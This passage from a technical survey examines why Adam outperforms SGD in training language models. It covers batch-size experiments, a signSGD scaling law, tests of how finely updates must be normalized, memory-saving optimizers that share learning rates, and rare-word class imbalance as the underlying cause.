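The batch-size experiments by Srećković and colleagues show little evidence that Adam suffers at small batch sizes, although the harm noise does to the sign rule might suggest it would. Each run used 1.3 billion tokens of text, and they tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimizers. They tried five learning rates at a batch size of 256 sequences and three at each of the other two sizes.

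| Batch size | Steps | Adam's perplexity | SGD's perplexity | Adam's best learning rate | SGD's best learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 40,000 | 28.77 | 30.76 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 256 | about 10,000 | 28.20 | 33.08 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 1,024 | about 2,500 | 29.36 | 65.94 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Adam's perplexity hardly changed, whereas SGD's more than doubled. Even at the smallest batch size, SGD's perplexity was 7% higher than Adam's.

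Because all runs used the same amount of text, larger batches also meant fewer steps. To separate the two effects, Srećković and colleagues trained models at batch sizes from 8 to 1,024 for 2,500 to 160,000 steps. With the number of steps fixed, the gap still grew with batch size. At any batch size, it shrank as training went on. With batches of 16, SGD overtook Adam in the longest run. The researchers concluded that SGD can train language models but is very slow at large batch sizes.

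One reason is that in a noisy coordinate, sign descent's average step grows with the square root of the batch size, $\sqrt B$, while SGD's stays the same. For a fixed amount of text, making the batch 16 times as large cuts the number of steps to a sixteenth. At the same learning rate, SGD goes roughly a sixteenth as far, and sign descent about a quarter as far.

Both methods can compensate with a higher learning rate, but the steepest directions limit how high SGD's can be. The table fits this explanation, since Adam's best learning rate was five times higher at the largest batch size than at the smallest, while SGD's was the same at both.

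Srećković and colleagues also investigated why SGD does worse than Adam at a batch size of 1,024. They combined the length of one optimizer's steps with the direction of the other's, and each combination performed about as well as the optimizer that supplied the direction. Capping the largest 10% of SGD's momentum entries at each step narrowed the gap with Adam but did not close it. These large entries appeared throughout the network, most often in the normalization layers. SGD's problem at large batch sizes is therefore mainly its direction, which a few large coordinates dominate even when there is little noise.

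Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, tested batches as small as a single sequence and removed momentum from SGD. They first trained a 30-million-weight model on 600 million tokens with SGD, Adam, Muon and Adafactor (a variant of Adam that uses less memory), tuning all the optimizers' settings and using batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. All four optimizers did best at the smallest batch size, where their losses were similar, and the differences grew with batch size.

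They then tested larger models with fewer tuning runs. The baseline was AdamW with batches of 512 sequences, and the other methods used a batch size of 1:

| Weights | Tokens | SGD compared with the baseline | Adam compared with the baseline | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | Slightly worse | Equal | Learning rate tuned for every method |
| 1.3 billion | 10 billion | Equal | Better | Four learning rates for SGD; standard settings for the baseline |

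For the larger model, SGD only matched a baseline with an untuned learning rate, and Adam at batch size 1 did better than both. SGD also needed nearly five million steps, compared with about 9,500 for the baseline. Batches of one or two sequences reduced computing efficiency by 30% to 70%, and Marek and colleagues do not recommend batches that small in practice.

Their main advice about Adam concerns $\beta_2$. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, $v$ remembers about 20 steps, which cover roughly 10,000 sequences at a batch size of 512 but only 20 at a batch size of 1. They recommend keeping this memory constant in tokens, so that a change in batch size from $B$ to $B^*$ changes $\beta_2$ to

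$$\beta_2^{*} = \beta_2^{\,B^*/B} .$$

Keeping the half-life of Adam's squared-gradient average fixed in tokens raises β2 from 0.95 at a batch size of 512 sequences to 0.9999 at a batch size of one. In a repeat of an earlier study where Adam did worse with batches of 16 and 32 than with batches of 128 and 256, scaling β2 this way removed the difference. One likely reason is that a short memory makes Adam more like sign descent, which is most vulnerable to gradient noise at small batch sizes.

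This advice also weakens the evidence that SGD can beat Adam. In the run with a billion weights where SGD finished ahead, Srećković and colleagues used batches of 16 short sequences and kept $\beta_2$ at 0.95, while the rule would give about 0.998 or higher. Adam might have won with a higher $\beta_2$, so it is safer to conclude that SGD comes close to Adam at very small batch sizes.

These studies are consistent with the full-batch results, which show that Adam's lead does not depend on gradient noise. But they show that the network and the text alone do not make SGD fail, because SGD does well on the same kind of model and data when it can take enough small steps. If Adam leads because it equalizes updates across coordinates, the benefit is faster progress per step. That makes a large difference to the final loss only when training has few steps for its amount of data, as is usual in large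 runs.

### A scaling law for signSGD

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues derived a scaling law that describes how noise, curvature and batch size interact. The formula predicts how the loss falls during training in a form of linear regression where each weight has its own curvature λ.

A weight at distance δ from its best value has an average gradient of λδ. In linear regression with random errors in the labels, each example's gradient noise is the label error times the input feature. The curvature λ is the average square of that feature, so the noise has a standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt\lambda$. For small signals, the formula for the average sign then gives

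$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sign}(g)] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sqrt B\;\frac{\lambda\,\delta}{\sqrt\lambda} \approx 0.8\,\sqrt B\,\sqrt\lambda\;\delta .$$

With noise, the average sign step is proportional to the distance δ instead of fixed in size. On average, signSGD therefore behaves like SGD with the gradient divided by $\sqrt\lambda$, as if the Hessian $H$ were replaced by its square root $H^{1/2}$. With curvatures of 100 and 1, SGD approaches the minimum 100 times as fast along the steep direction as along the flat one, while for signSGD the ratio is only 10. Newton's method would approach it equally fast along both.

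This also gives a reason to divide by $\sqrt v$, as Adam does. In noisy coordinates, $\sqrt v$ is close to the standard deviation of the noise, and so proportional to $\sqrt\lambda$. Wang and colleagues used this argument to extend their law to RMSprop and Adam, but did not prove the extension.

The law splits the excess loss, the part that training can remove, into two terms:

$$\text{excess loss after } k \text{ steps} \approx S(t_k) + \sum_{j<k} K(t_k-t_j)\,\eta_j^2, \qquad t_k = \sqrt B\,\sum_{j<k}\eta_j .$$

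The first term is what the model has yet to learn, and the second is the remaining effect of noise from earlier steps. Both depend on a training time $t$ that advances at a rate proportional to $\sqrt B$, where $B$ is the batch size. SGD's training time is the sum of the learning rates, whatever the batch size.

For a given task, $q$ measures how quickly curvature falls from one direction to the next, and $s$ is larger when more of what the model must learn lies in steep directions. Within its own training time, signSGD learns faster than SGD, because $S$ shrinks as $t^{-2s}$ instead of $t^{-s}$. But the effect of past noise fades more slowly under signSGD, because $K$ shrinks as $t^{-(2-2/q)}$ instead of $t^{-(2-1/q)}$.

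Which effect matters more depends on the task. The table applies the law with $q = 4$ and an amount of data $D$. The efficient batch size is the largest one that does not substantially increase the loss for the same amount of data.

| Task | $s$ | Excess loss, SGD | Excess loss, signSGD | Efficient batch size, SGD | Efficient batch size, signSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | $D^{-0.8}$ | $D^{-0.8}$ | $D^{0.2}$ | $D^{0.6}$ |
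| Hard | 0.3 | $D^{-0.3}$ | $D^{-0.55}$ | constant | $D^{0.09}$ |
| Very hard | 0.1 | $D^{-0.1}$ | $D^{-0.2}$ | constant | constant |

On the easy task, both methods learn equally well from the same data, but signSGD can use larger batches and so needs fewer steps. In a simulation with 32,000 examples, the largest batch that kept the loss within 20% of its value at batch size 1 was 2,000 for signSGD and 16 for SGD. On the hard task, signSGD also learns more from the data. Ten times as much data cuts its excess loss by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 2 for SGD.

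The square root of $H$ depends on the assumptions that the noise is largest where the curvature is highest and that the directions of curvature line up with individual weights. Wang and colleagues tested both in simulations with the same total noise. SignSGD's advantage weakened when they rotated the problem so that each direction of curvature mixed many weights. It disappeared when the noise was no longer closely tied to curvature.

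The theory also assumes bell-shaped noise, power-law patterns in the data, label errors that dominate the noise, and training that continues past the early phase, when signs are mostly right. The main theorem therefore does not cover lopsided noise like the +10 and −1 example, where the average sign can point the wrong way.

To test the formula on language, they trained a model with about 0.1 billion weights on 10 billion tokens, using signSGD and Adam. They fitted the formula's seven constants to the loss curves for batch sizes of 64 and 128. The formula then closely predicted the curve for a batch size of 256 for both optimizers. It also predicted the curve for a learning-rate schedule left out of the fit.

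This supports the $\sqrt B$ in the training time, though only for one further doubling of the batch size. The test provides little evidence about the $\sqrt H$, because Wang and colleagues did not measure whether noise follows curvature in the language model. They also did not train the model with SGD, so the experiment does not show that the proposed mechanism explains SGD's deficit.

The small-batch studies allow a rough check of the law. If the law extends to Adam and language modelling is a hard task in the law's sense, Adam should learn clearly more than SGD from the same data even at batch size 1. Marek and colleagues found only a small difference, which fits the easy case better. But for easy tasks the law also requires the learning rate to grow with $\sqrt B$, or 32-fold from batch size 1 to 1,024, and they found that Adam's best learning rate rose only about threefold.

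## Must the normalization act on each coordinate separately?

Most weights in a language model do not need separate normalization for each coordinate. A group of weights can share one learning rate with little or no loss of performance, as long as each token keeps its own rate in the prediction layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. This counts against the strict form of the sign-descent view, in which Adam's advantage comes from equalizing updates across all coordinates.

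### Four levels of normalization

An optimizer can measure the typical size of the gradient over the whole model, a layer, a neuron or a single weight. A weight matrix turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, and each output neuron has its own set of weights, one for each input. (Some papers call this set a row and others a column.)

The table shows a model with two layers. Each layer has two output neurons, and each neuron has two weights. Every rule divides each gradient by the root mean square of the gradients in its group. Steps are given in multiples of the learning rate.

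| Neuron | Gradients | Whole model | Each layer | Each output neuron | Each coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, A | 8, 6 | 2.25, 1.69 | 1.60, 1.20 | 1.13, 0.85 | 1, 1 |
| Layer 1, B | 0.08, 0.06 | 0.023, 0.017 | 0.016, 0.012 | 1.13, 0.85 | 1, 1 |
| Layer 2, C | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.23, 0.17 | 1.60, 1.20 | 1.13, 0.85 | 1, 1 |
| Layer 2, D | 0.008, 0.006 | 0.0023, 0.0017 | 0.016, 0.012 | 1.13, 0.85 | 1, 1 |

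The four views of Adam lead to different predictions. If the signs of single coordinates contain nearly all the useful information, any coarser rule should do worse than Adam. If Adam works by evening out updates, the right level of normalization depends on where the gradients are uneven. Liu and colleagues measured whole matrices, so their results cannot show where that is.

On the damping view, weights with similar noise can share a denominator. Each weight keeps its own average $m$, so its step still shrinks when its recent gradients cancel. On the curvature view, weights can share a rate if they belong to the same block of the Hessian and have similar curvature.

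Normalizing the whole model at once is too coarse, since normalized gradient descent did worse than sign descent in full-batch training. It is still unclear how much finer the normalization must be.

### Sign descent as steepest descent

Each level of normalization corresponds to a way of measuring the size of a step. A small step $\Delta$ changes the loss by about $\sum_i g_i\Delta_i$. To find the best step we have to limit its size, and how we measure size determines the update rule.

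Suppose that no weight may move by more than $s$. Each term $g_i\Delta_i$ is then lowest at $\Delta_i = -s\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which is sign descent, and the loss falls by about $s\lVert g\rVert_1$. Sign descent is therefore steepest descent in the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute entry of a vector. If the limit applies instead to the total length of the step, the best step is $-s\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2$, which points along the negative gradient. If it applies to the length of the step in each block of weights, the best step normalizes each block separately, as Balles and colleagues pointed out.

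Curvature determines how large $s$ should be. With the constant $L_\infty$ defined earlier, a sign step changes the loss by at most

$$-s\,\lVert g\rVert_1 + \tfrac12 L_\infty s^2 .$$

This is lowest at $s = \lVert g\rVert_1/L_\infty$, which guarantees a decrease of $\lVert g\rVert_1^2/(2L_\infty)$, the figure used earlier to compare sign descent with gradient descent.

Balles and colleagues also proved a limit on $L_\infty$ for a Hessian $H$ without negative curvature. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions. If $\bar\lambda$ is their average and $d$ the number of weights, then

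$$L_\infty \le \frac{d\,\bar\lambda}{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sum_i |H_{ii}|}{\sum_{i,j}|H_{ij}|} .$$

The share $\rho$ is 1 if all of the Hessian lies on its diagonal, so that no weight's gradient depends on another weight. For a quadratic loss with highest curvature $\lambda_{\max}$, it follows that sign descent's guaranteed decrease is at least

$$\phi(g)\;\rho\;\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\bar\lambda}, \qquad \phi(g) = \frac{\lVert g\rVert_1^2}{d\,\lVert g\rVert_2^2},$$

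times that of gradient descent. The density $\phi$ is 1 if all gradient entries are equally large and $1/d$ if only one is not zero. This puts numbers on the two conditions given earlier, a Hessian concentrated on its diagonal and a highest curvature far above the average, and adds that the gradient should be dense. In the earlier example with a thousand weights, $\phi$ and $\rho$ were 1 and the highest curvature was 500 times the average, so the advantage was 500-fold. If only one weight in a hundred had a gradient, the guaranteed advantage would be fivefold.

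Balles and Hennig used quadratic losses with 100 weights to test the effect of orientation. In one problem, all curvatures lay between 0.1 and 1.1. In the other, 90% lay between 0 and 1 and the rest between 30 and 60, as in some measurements of neural networks. They ran each problem with its principal directions aligned with the individual weights, and again after a random rotation, which on average leaves about 1.6% of the Hessian's total on the diagonal.

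With even curvature and no noise, gradient descent was far ahead on both the aligned and rotated problems, but noise removed most of its lead. With uneven curvature, sign descent clearly won on the aligned problem and only matched gradient descent on the rotated one. Balles and Hennig cite a 1988 study that found 10% to 60% of the Hessian on the diagonal in simple networks, but they considered the evidence for real problems far from conclusive.

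Bernstein and colleagues stated a similar condition that includes noise. They compared the gradient's density with the densities of the noise $\sigma$ and of the limits $L$ on each coordinate's curvature, through the ratios

$$\frac{\sqrt{\phi(L)}}{\phi(g)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\phi(\sigma)}{\phi(g)} .$$

If both ratios are much greater than 1, SGD should do better. If neither is, signSGD may converge as fast or faster. If only one is, the theory does not favour either method. In a small convolutional network, both the gradient and the noise were dense. Bernstein and colleagues warned that these ratios compare upper bounds, and that the curvature ratio more reliably indicates when signSGD will lose than when it will win.

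### Signum across four model sizes

Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2024) ran the large language-model test most favourable to sign methods, in *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models*. They trained models with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion non-embedding weights on about 20 tokens of web text per weight, and compared SGD, Adam, Signum, Lion and a version of Adafactor with momentum. Adafactor stores only row and column averages of the squared gradients.

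They first varied the learning rate by factors of $\sqrt{10}$, then varied the other settings one at a time around the best rate. They measured the final loss and stability, meaning how little the loss worsens when the learning rate is wrong. Every method except SGD performed about equally well on both measures at all four model sizes. This remained true when they trained the smallest model for four times as long.

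Signum's best learning rate was a tenth of Adam's in the smallest model and about a third in the others. The calculation by Zhou and colleagues described earlier gives a ratio of about 0.18 for a momentum constant of 0.9, between these two values. Adam behaved almost exactly like Signum when $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were equal. With $\beta_2$ fixed at 0.95, Adam was less sensitive than Signum to the choice of $\beta_1$.

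Later comparisons were less favorable to Signum. Orvieto and Gower found an extra loss of about 0.06 per token. The earlier study's coarse tuning is one of two features that could have hidden a difference of that size. Zhao and colleagues tried learning rates spaced by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, so the best rate tried can differ from the true optimum by a factor of about 1.8. They also did not tune the settings jointly, and they found that changing some of the other defaults could lower the loss by up to 0.02.

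The other is the short context of 512 tokens. A batch of 256 sequences contained only about 131,000 tokens, so even the smallest model took 25,000 steps. Longer sequences would have required fewer steps for the same amount of text, and Eschenhagen and colleagues found that Signum fell further behind when larger batches reduced the number of steps. But Adam kept its lead when Orvieto and Gower changed the sequence length, so context length is probably not the whole explanation.

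### One learning rate per layer

Signum evens out layers, neurons and coordinates at once, so its success does not show which of these matters. To find out, Zhao and colleagues built Adalayer, a version of Adam that keeps one average of squared gradients for each layer:

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} g_{t,i}^2 ,$$

where $p$ is the number of weights in the layer. Each weight still has its own momentum average $m$.

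Adalayer beat SGD but did worse than Adam and was much more sensitive to the learning rate. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the prediction layer was responsible, because some tokens appear far more often than others. When they gave each token's weights in that layer their own average, Adalayer recovered most of Adam's performance and stability. With 32,000 tokens and a width of 1,024, this correction needs only 32,000 rates for the layer's roughly 33 million weights.

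The corrected version used learning rates that differed by orders of magnitude between tokens but were very similar across the other weight matrices. The rates for LayerNorm's trainable scaling factors were much lower, which means their gradients were larger. This fits Srećković and colleagues' finding about where SGD's largest momentum entries occur.

Zhao and colleagues then used corrected Adalayer on only some of the weights:

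| Corrected Adalayer on | Treatment of the other weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction layer | SGD | Better than SGD alone, but unstable |
| Prediction layer, with LayerNorm weights left untrained | SGD | More stable, but a worse final loss |
| Prediction layer and LayerNorm | SGD | About as good as corrected Adalayer everywhere |
| All matrices except the prediction layer | SGD | Better than SGD alone, but unstable |
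| Prediction layer and LayerNorm | One shared rate that adapts during training | Equal to corrected Adalayer everywhere, slightly worse than Adam |

The combinations with SGD have two learning rates, and Zhao and colleagues varied only SGD's, which could have made the combinations look more stable than they are. To check this, they ran 1,000 batches through an untrained model, measured each layer's average squared gradient, and kept these values fixed during training except in the prediction layer and LayerNorm. The smaller model almost matched corrected Adalayer, and the larger one came close to Adam's best result. When they fixed the values in every layer, training quickly diverged.

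Most matrices need a suitable learning rate, but that rate hardly needs to change during training or vary across the weights within a matrix. LayerNorm needs rates that adapt, although Adalayer used only one rate at a time for each set of LayerNorm weights. The small remaining gap to Adam may come from matrices that need more than one rate.

### Rotating the coordinates

Another way to test whether individual coordinates matter is to mix them. Before each step, the experimenter rotates the gradient, computes Adam's update in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the update back. This doesn't change SGD's path, but it changes Adam's because each denominator now applies to a mixture of weights rather than a single weight.

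In *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*, Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2024) trained a GPT-2 model of 124 million weights with Adam, with Adam in rotated coordinates, and with AdaSGD, which uses one adaptive rate for the whole model. Adam learned fastest, followed by AdaSGD and then rotated Adam. When they tripled the learning rate, Adam improved, rotated Adam got worse and AdaSGD failed completely.

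They estimated a smoothness constant for each method, and a lower constant predicts faster training. AdaSGD's constant per weight is the highest curvature. Adam's is the sum of the absolute values of the Hessian's entries, divided by the number of weights. Rotating the coordinates changes that sum but not the highest curvature.

| | Adam | AdaSGD | Rotated Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, GPT-2 | 2.35 | 4.24 | 14.37 |
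| Constant, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 0.0036 | 1.54 | 0.99 |
| Training loss, ResNet-18 | 0.036 | 0.079 | 0.049 |

The constants rank the three methods correctly on both models, but their sizes are harder to interpret. Adam's constant is about 400 times better than AdaSGD's on the image network but less than twice as good on the language model, even though Adam's advantage is usually greater on language models.

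Xie and colleagues extended their theory to a blockwise Adam in which each block of weights shares one $v$. Its constant is the smallest possible sum of the entries of a diagonal matrix that has at least as much curvature as the Hessian in every direction and equal entries within each block. For a loss whose four weights have separate curvatures of 100, 100, 1 and 1, the constant is 400 with a single block. It is 202 whether each pair of weights with equal curvature shares a block or each weight has its own.

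Splitting a block never raises the constant, so by this measure Adam is at least as good as any coarser version. But the example shows that sharing a rate doesn't raise the constant either when the curvatures in a block are equal. The coarser version then has the stronger guarantee, because its theorem bounds a measure of the gradient that is never smaller than the one in Adam's theorem. The theorem covers Adam without momentum.

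In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) varied which weights the rotation mixed together. Mixing all the weights slowed the training of GPT-2 by 16% and of a small image transformer by 96%, but hardly affected a ResNet-50. Mixing weights only within each layer did less harm, and mixing only those that leave the same input neuron did less still. Mixing only the weights that feed the same output neuron did no significant harm to any of the three models, and GPT-2 even improved slightly.

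This last result is the clearest evidence against the strict sign-descent view. The rotation scrambles the signs of the individual weights and makes their values of $v$ more alike, much as if each neuron had a single shared $v$. If Adam depended on the signs of the original coordinates, it should have done worse under the rotation.

It is less certain exactly how much rotating everything slows Adam. Together, the two GPT-2 results would make AdaSGD less than 16% slower than Adam, but Zhao and colleagues found AdaSGD only marginally better than SGD. The two GPT-2 teams also built their rotations differently, and Xie and colleagues gave their adaptive methods the same learning rate in the main comparison.

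Maes and colleagues also rotated one type of layer at a time. Most were not very sensitive to it. Rotating the embedding layer did the most damage, but the damage became unnoticeable when they mixed only the weights belonging to the same token. But for the value weights of attention, mixing within each output neuron did as much harm as mixing the whole layer.

The original coordinates are not the best ones either. GPT-2 trained faster than with ordinary Adam when Maes and colleagues rotated each layer to follow the singular vectors of its gradient matrix, updating the rotation every few hundred steps. *Conda* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a related optimizer that projects its updates into another set of directions and normalizes the columns there.

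These experiments also exposed weaknesses in two theories. Xie and colleagues' constant predicted the harm from rotating everything and the benefit from following the singular vectors, but it also worsened under rotations within output neurons, although those rotations did no harm. The idea that the Hessian consists of separate blocks was only partly right. The Hessian's entries were largest between weights of the same neuron, but the many small entries linking different layers had a greater combined influence on how the gradient changed.

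### Optimizers with fewer learning rates

Several optimizers now use these findings to save memory. *Adam-mini* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides the weights into blocks based on the Hessian's structure and gives each block one learning rate. This removes at least 99.9% of the rates in $v$, so the optimizer needs half as much memory as AdamW. It matched or beat AdamW on language models with 39 million to 13 billion weights.

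In *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design*, Glentis, Li and colleagues (2025) compared levels of normalization directly. They trained models on web text using SGD without momentum, normalizing each batch gradient in one of four ways. The table gives the models' perplexities.

| Method | 60 million weights | 130 million | 350 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 30.05 | 23.13 | 18.77 |
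| Adam, stabilized version | 28.77 | 22.20 | 16.80 |
| Singular values, as in Muon | 34.15 | 25.25 | 18.73 |
| Weights of each output neuron | 39.89 | 28.85 | 20.38 |
| Weights of each input neuron | 79.27 | 37.67 | 21.63 |
| Each coordinate (signSGD) | 54.36 | 40.42 | 27.95 |

Normalizing each output neuron beat normalizing each coordinate at every size. The comparison somewhat disadvantages per-coordinate normalization, because signs are especially vulnerable to noise without momentum, while normalizing a whole neuron preserves the relative sizes of its gradients. Using momentum in both methods would better isolate the effect of the level of normalization.

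Normalizing by input neuron did badly mainly because of the prediction layer. There, each input neuron connects to every token in the vocabulary, so the gradients of very frequent tokens remained much larger than those of other tokens. Some normalized entries reached 150, which destabilized training. Normalizing by output neuron avoids this because each token has its own output neuron.

Glentis and colleagues then added momentum to the prediction layer only, where the gradient was noisiest. The resulting optimizer, SCALE, matched or beat Adam on models with 60 million to one billion weights, using 35% to 45% as much memory. On a model with seven billion weights, SCALE reached a lower perplexity than Muon.

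*From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) lists SCALE, MOGA and RMNP as other optimizers that mainly normalize by output neuron. It also describes NorMuon, which rescales each output neuron after a Muon step, and SinkGD, which alternates between normalizing by output neuron and by input neuron. The *RMNP* paper (2026) proves that normalizing momentum by output neuron has convergence guarantees that match Muon's.

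### Which weights need their own rate?

Kalra, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account in *When Can You Get Away with Low Memory Adam?*. They trained models with ordinary Adam and measured how similar the values of $v$ were within each group of weights, using the squared mean of the values divided by their variance. This ratio is 200 for values of 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.1, so replacing them with their average would lose little. It is 0.33 for 4, 0, 0 and 0, where the average would be a poor substitute.

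In GPT-style models, the best way to share $v$ depended on the type of weight:

| Weights | Sharing that fits best | Separate rates that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and prediction layer | Across the weights of one token | One per token |
| Attention queries and keys | Across inputs | One per output neuron |
| Attention values and output projection | Across outputs | One per input neuron |
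| Most feed-forward layers | Across outputs | One per input neuron |
| LayerNorm before feed-forward layers | Across the whole set | One per set |
| LayerNorm before attention and at the end of the model | None | One per weight |

The result for attention values fits the rotation experiments. If the value weights need a different rate for each input, mixing the inputs of an output neuron should hurt performance, as Maes and colleagues found. For queries and keys, the differences between outputs probably reflect the separate attention heads, each of which learns at its own pace.

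Different values of $v$ do not prove that the weights need different rates. By that measure, about 35% of the values in $v$ appeared dispensable at Adam's best learning rate. But SlimAdam, an optimizer built by Kalra and colleagues, removed 98% of them when training a model with about 124 million weights and still matched Adam's performance and tolerance for different learning rates.

The savings may be smaller in fine-tuning. When Kalra and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights, the values of $v$ varied more within every type of layer, especially in the queries and keys. *Gefen* (2026) introduces an optimizer that infers its groups from the first gradients of training, and it also reports that the pattern this optimizer relies on was clear in pretraining but less clear in fine-tuning.

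For weight matrices, then, a single row or column is the finest level that pretraining experiments have shown to matter. The evidence is strongest for the prediction layer, where sharing one rate across all tokens made Adalayer clearly worse than Adam. Embeddings also seem to need a rate for each token, since mixing different tokens' weights slowed training. Zhao and colleagues, however, found little benefit from separate rates in the embedding layer. GPT-2 normally uses the same weights for embeddings and prediction, so the rotation experiment may have affected both.

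The weights most likely to need separate rates are the LayerNorm weights before attention and at the end of the model, which are a tiny fraction of the total. Zhao and colleagues showed that LayerNorm needs adaptive rates, but they came close to matching Adam with one rate for each set of LayerNorm weights, so this doesn't establish that each weight needs its own. Sharing rates within only those sets, while leaving the rest of Adam unchanged, would test whether any weight in a language model needs its own rate.

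## What in language data makes equal steps useful?

Language data makes equal steps useful because it contains many rare words. The weights that predict these words have small gradients but are far from their best values, so gradient descent learns the words slowly. Rare words together make up much of any text, so learning them slowly keeps the average loss high. This explanation has strong evidence in language models, but experiments from 2026 show that Adam can also do better than gradient descent on data without rare classes and worse on data full of them.

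### Many rare words

In ordinary text, the frequency $\pi_k$ of the $k$th most frequent word is roughly proportional to $1/k$, a pattern known as Zipf's law. The second most frequent word appears about half as often as the most frequent one, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. Tokens roughly follow the law too. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed it exactly, the most frequent token would make up 8.8% of the text, and the 10,000th would appear about once in 114,000 tokens. But the tokens outside the top hundred would together make up more than half of the text.

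A language model chooses the next token from its vocabulary, so each token is a class in a classification problem. In 2024, Kunstner and colleagues described language data as having heavy-tailed class imbalance, meaning that rare classes together account for a large share of the examples. In a two-class problem where 99% of examples belong to one class, by contrast, a model that never learns the other class does badly on only 1% of the data. Standard image collections usually have about the same number of examples in every class.

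The weighted quadratic from the earlier discussion of update sizes shows what imbalance does to gradient descent. Take three parameters that all start at 1, with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.001 in the loss:

$$\tfrac12\left(w_1^2 + 0.1\,w_2^2 + 0.001\,w_3^2\right).$$

A learning rate of 1 brings the first parameter to zero in one step, and any rate above 2 makes it diverge. After 100 steps at a rate of 1, the second parameter is almost zero, but the third still has 90% of its error. Even a rate of 1.9 leaves 83%. Sign descent with a step size of 0.01 brings all three to zero in 100 steps.

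With only three parameters, the third hardly matters, because it accounts for less than 0.1% of the initial loss. But under Zipf's law, the number of parameters with small weights grows as fast as those weights shrink. For example, the thousand words ranked 1,001 to 2,000 together make up about as much of the text as the hundred ranked 101 to 200.

### Loss by word frequency

Kunstner and colleagues first looked for this pattern in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer transformer, trained on the WikiText-103 dataset. They sorted the tokens by frequency and split them into ten groups that each covered about 10% of the data. Adam reduced the loss in every group, while SGD reduced it for frequent tokens but made little or no progress on rare ones. After 15,000 steps, SGD's loss on the group with the rarest tokens was higher than at the start.

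Rare words might simply be harder to predict, so Kunstner and colleagues created the same imbalance in image data. They took 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and added 51,200 copies, each with one of 1,024 barcodes in a corner. Each combination of digit and barcode counted as a separate class with five images. About half of the data belonged to 10 common classes and the rest to 10,240 rare ones.

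On the original digits, full-batch gradient descent and Adam both brought a small convolutional network's loss to zero. On the mixed data, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both halves. The barcodes themselves were not the obstacle, since both methods reached a negligible error within 200 steps when the network trained only on barcoded images, where all classes were equally rare.

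They repeated the comparison with two subsets of ImageNet, each with about 10,000 photographs. One had 10 images per class, and in the other the frequency of the $k$th most common class was proportional to $1/k$. With a ResNet-18, SGD and Adam performed similarly on the balanced subset, but Adam clearly outperformed SGD on the imbalanced one. The result was the same with an image transformer.

The gap appeared even in a linear model trained to fit 22,528 examples from 4,095 classes of very unequal size, with random inputs unrelated to the labels. Gradient descent again fell behind Adam on the rare classes.

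Kunstner and colleagues trained only the last layer of a one-layer transformer, in full batch, to find out which part of Adam helps. Sign descent behaved much like Adam in every word-frequency group. Momentum and dividing the whole gradient by its length also helped, but neither narrowed the gap between common and rare words as much.

If imbalance slows SGD, giving rare classes more weight in the loss should speed it up. Kunstner and colleagues tested this on four problems. Weights of $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$, which give a word 100 times the weight if it is 10,000 times as rare, consistently improved SGD. Weights of $1/\pi_k$ worked even better on the linear model and the digits but worse on text and ImageNet, because SGD then minimizes a quite different loss. Reweighting did not improve Adam.

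The measurements on GPT-2 show only a correlation, but the other experiments change the imbalance and keep most other things fixed. Adding imbalance to easy image tasks created the gap, and partly correcting for imbalance reduced the gap. These experiments are stronger evidence than Liu and colleagues' plots of uneven gradients.

### How frequencies set both gradient and curvature

The prediction layer has one row of weights for each token. Let $x$ be the internal state that the layer receives, $p_k$ the probability that the model gives to token $k$, and $y$ the token that actually comes next. For one example, the gradient and Hessian of row $k$ are

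$$(p_k - \mathbf 1[y=k])\,x, \qquad p_k(1-p_k)\,x x^{\mathsf T},$$

where $\mathbf 1[y=k]$ is 1 if $k$ is the right answer and 0 otherwise.

Before training, each of the $c$ tokens has a probability of $1/c$, so all rows have the same curvature. Now suppose the model has learned to give the right token a substantial probability $p$, and each wrong token only about $1/c$. The examples in which $k$ is the right answer then dominate both quantities in row $k$. They make up a share $\pi_k$ of the data, so for tokens much more common than $1/c$,

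$$\text{gradient} \approx -(1-p)\,\pi_k\,\bar x_k, \qquad \text{Hessian} \approx p(1-p)\,\pi_k\,\bar H_k .$$

Here $\bar x_k$ and $\bar H_k$ are the averages of $x$ and $xx^{\mathsf T}$ over those examples. Both expressions contain $\pi_k$, so if two tokens have similar averages and the same $p$, but one is a thousand times rarer, the rarer token's row has a gradient and a curvature a thousand times smaller. Dividing by the size of the gradient then also corrects for curvature.

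This explains why gradient size should follow curvature in language models, which the curvature view of Adam had left unexplained. In the linear model, Kunstner and colleagues also found that Hessian entries linking different rows were orders of magnitude smaller than those within a row. One learning rate per token is therefore a natural correction, as the experiments with shared learning rates suggested. But gradient size does not always follow curvature. The relation emerged only as training progressed, and Kunstner and colleagues could choose other weights for the same model at which larger gradients went with lower curvature.

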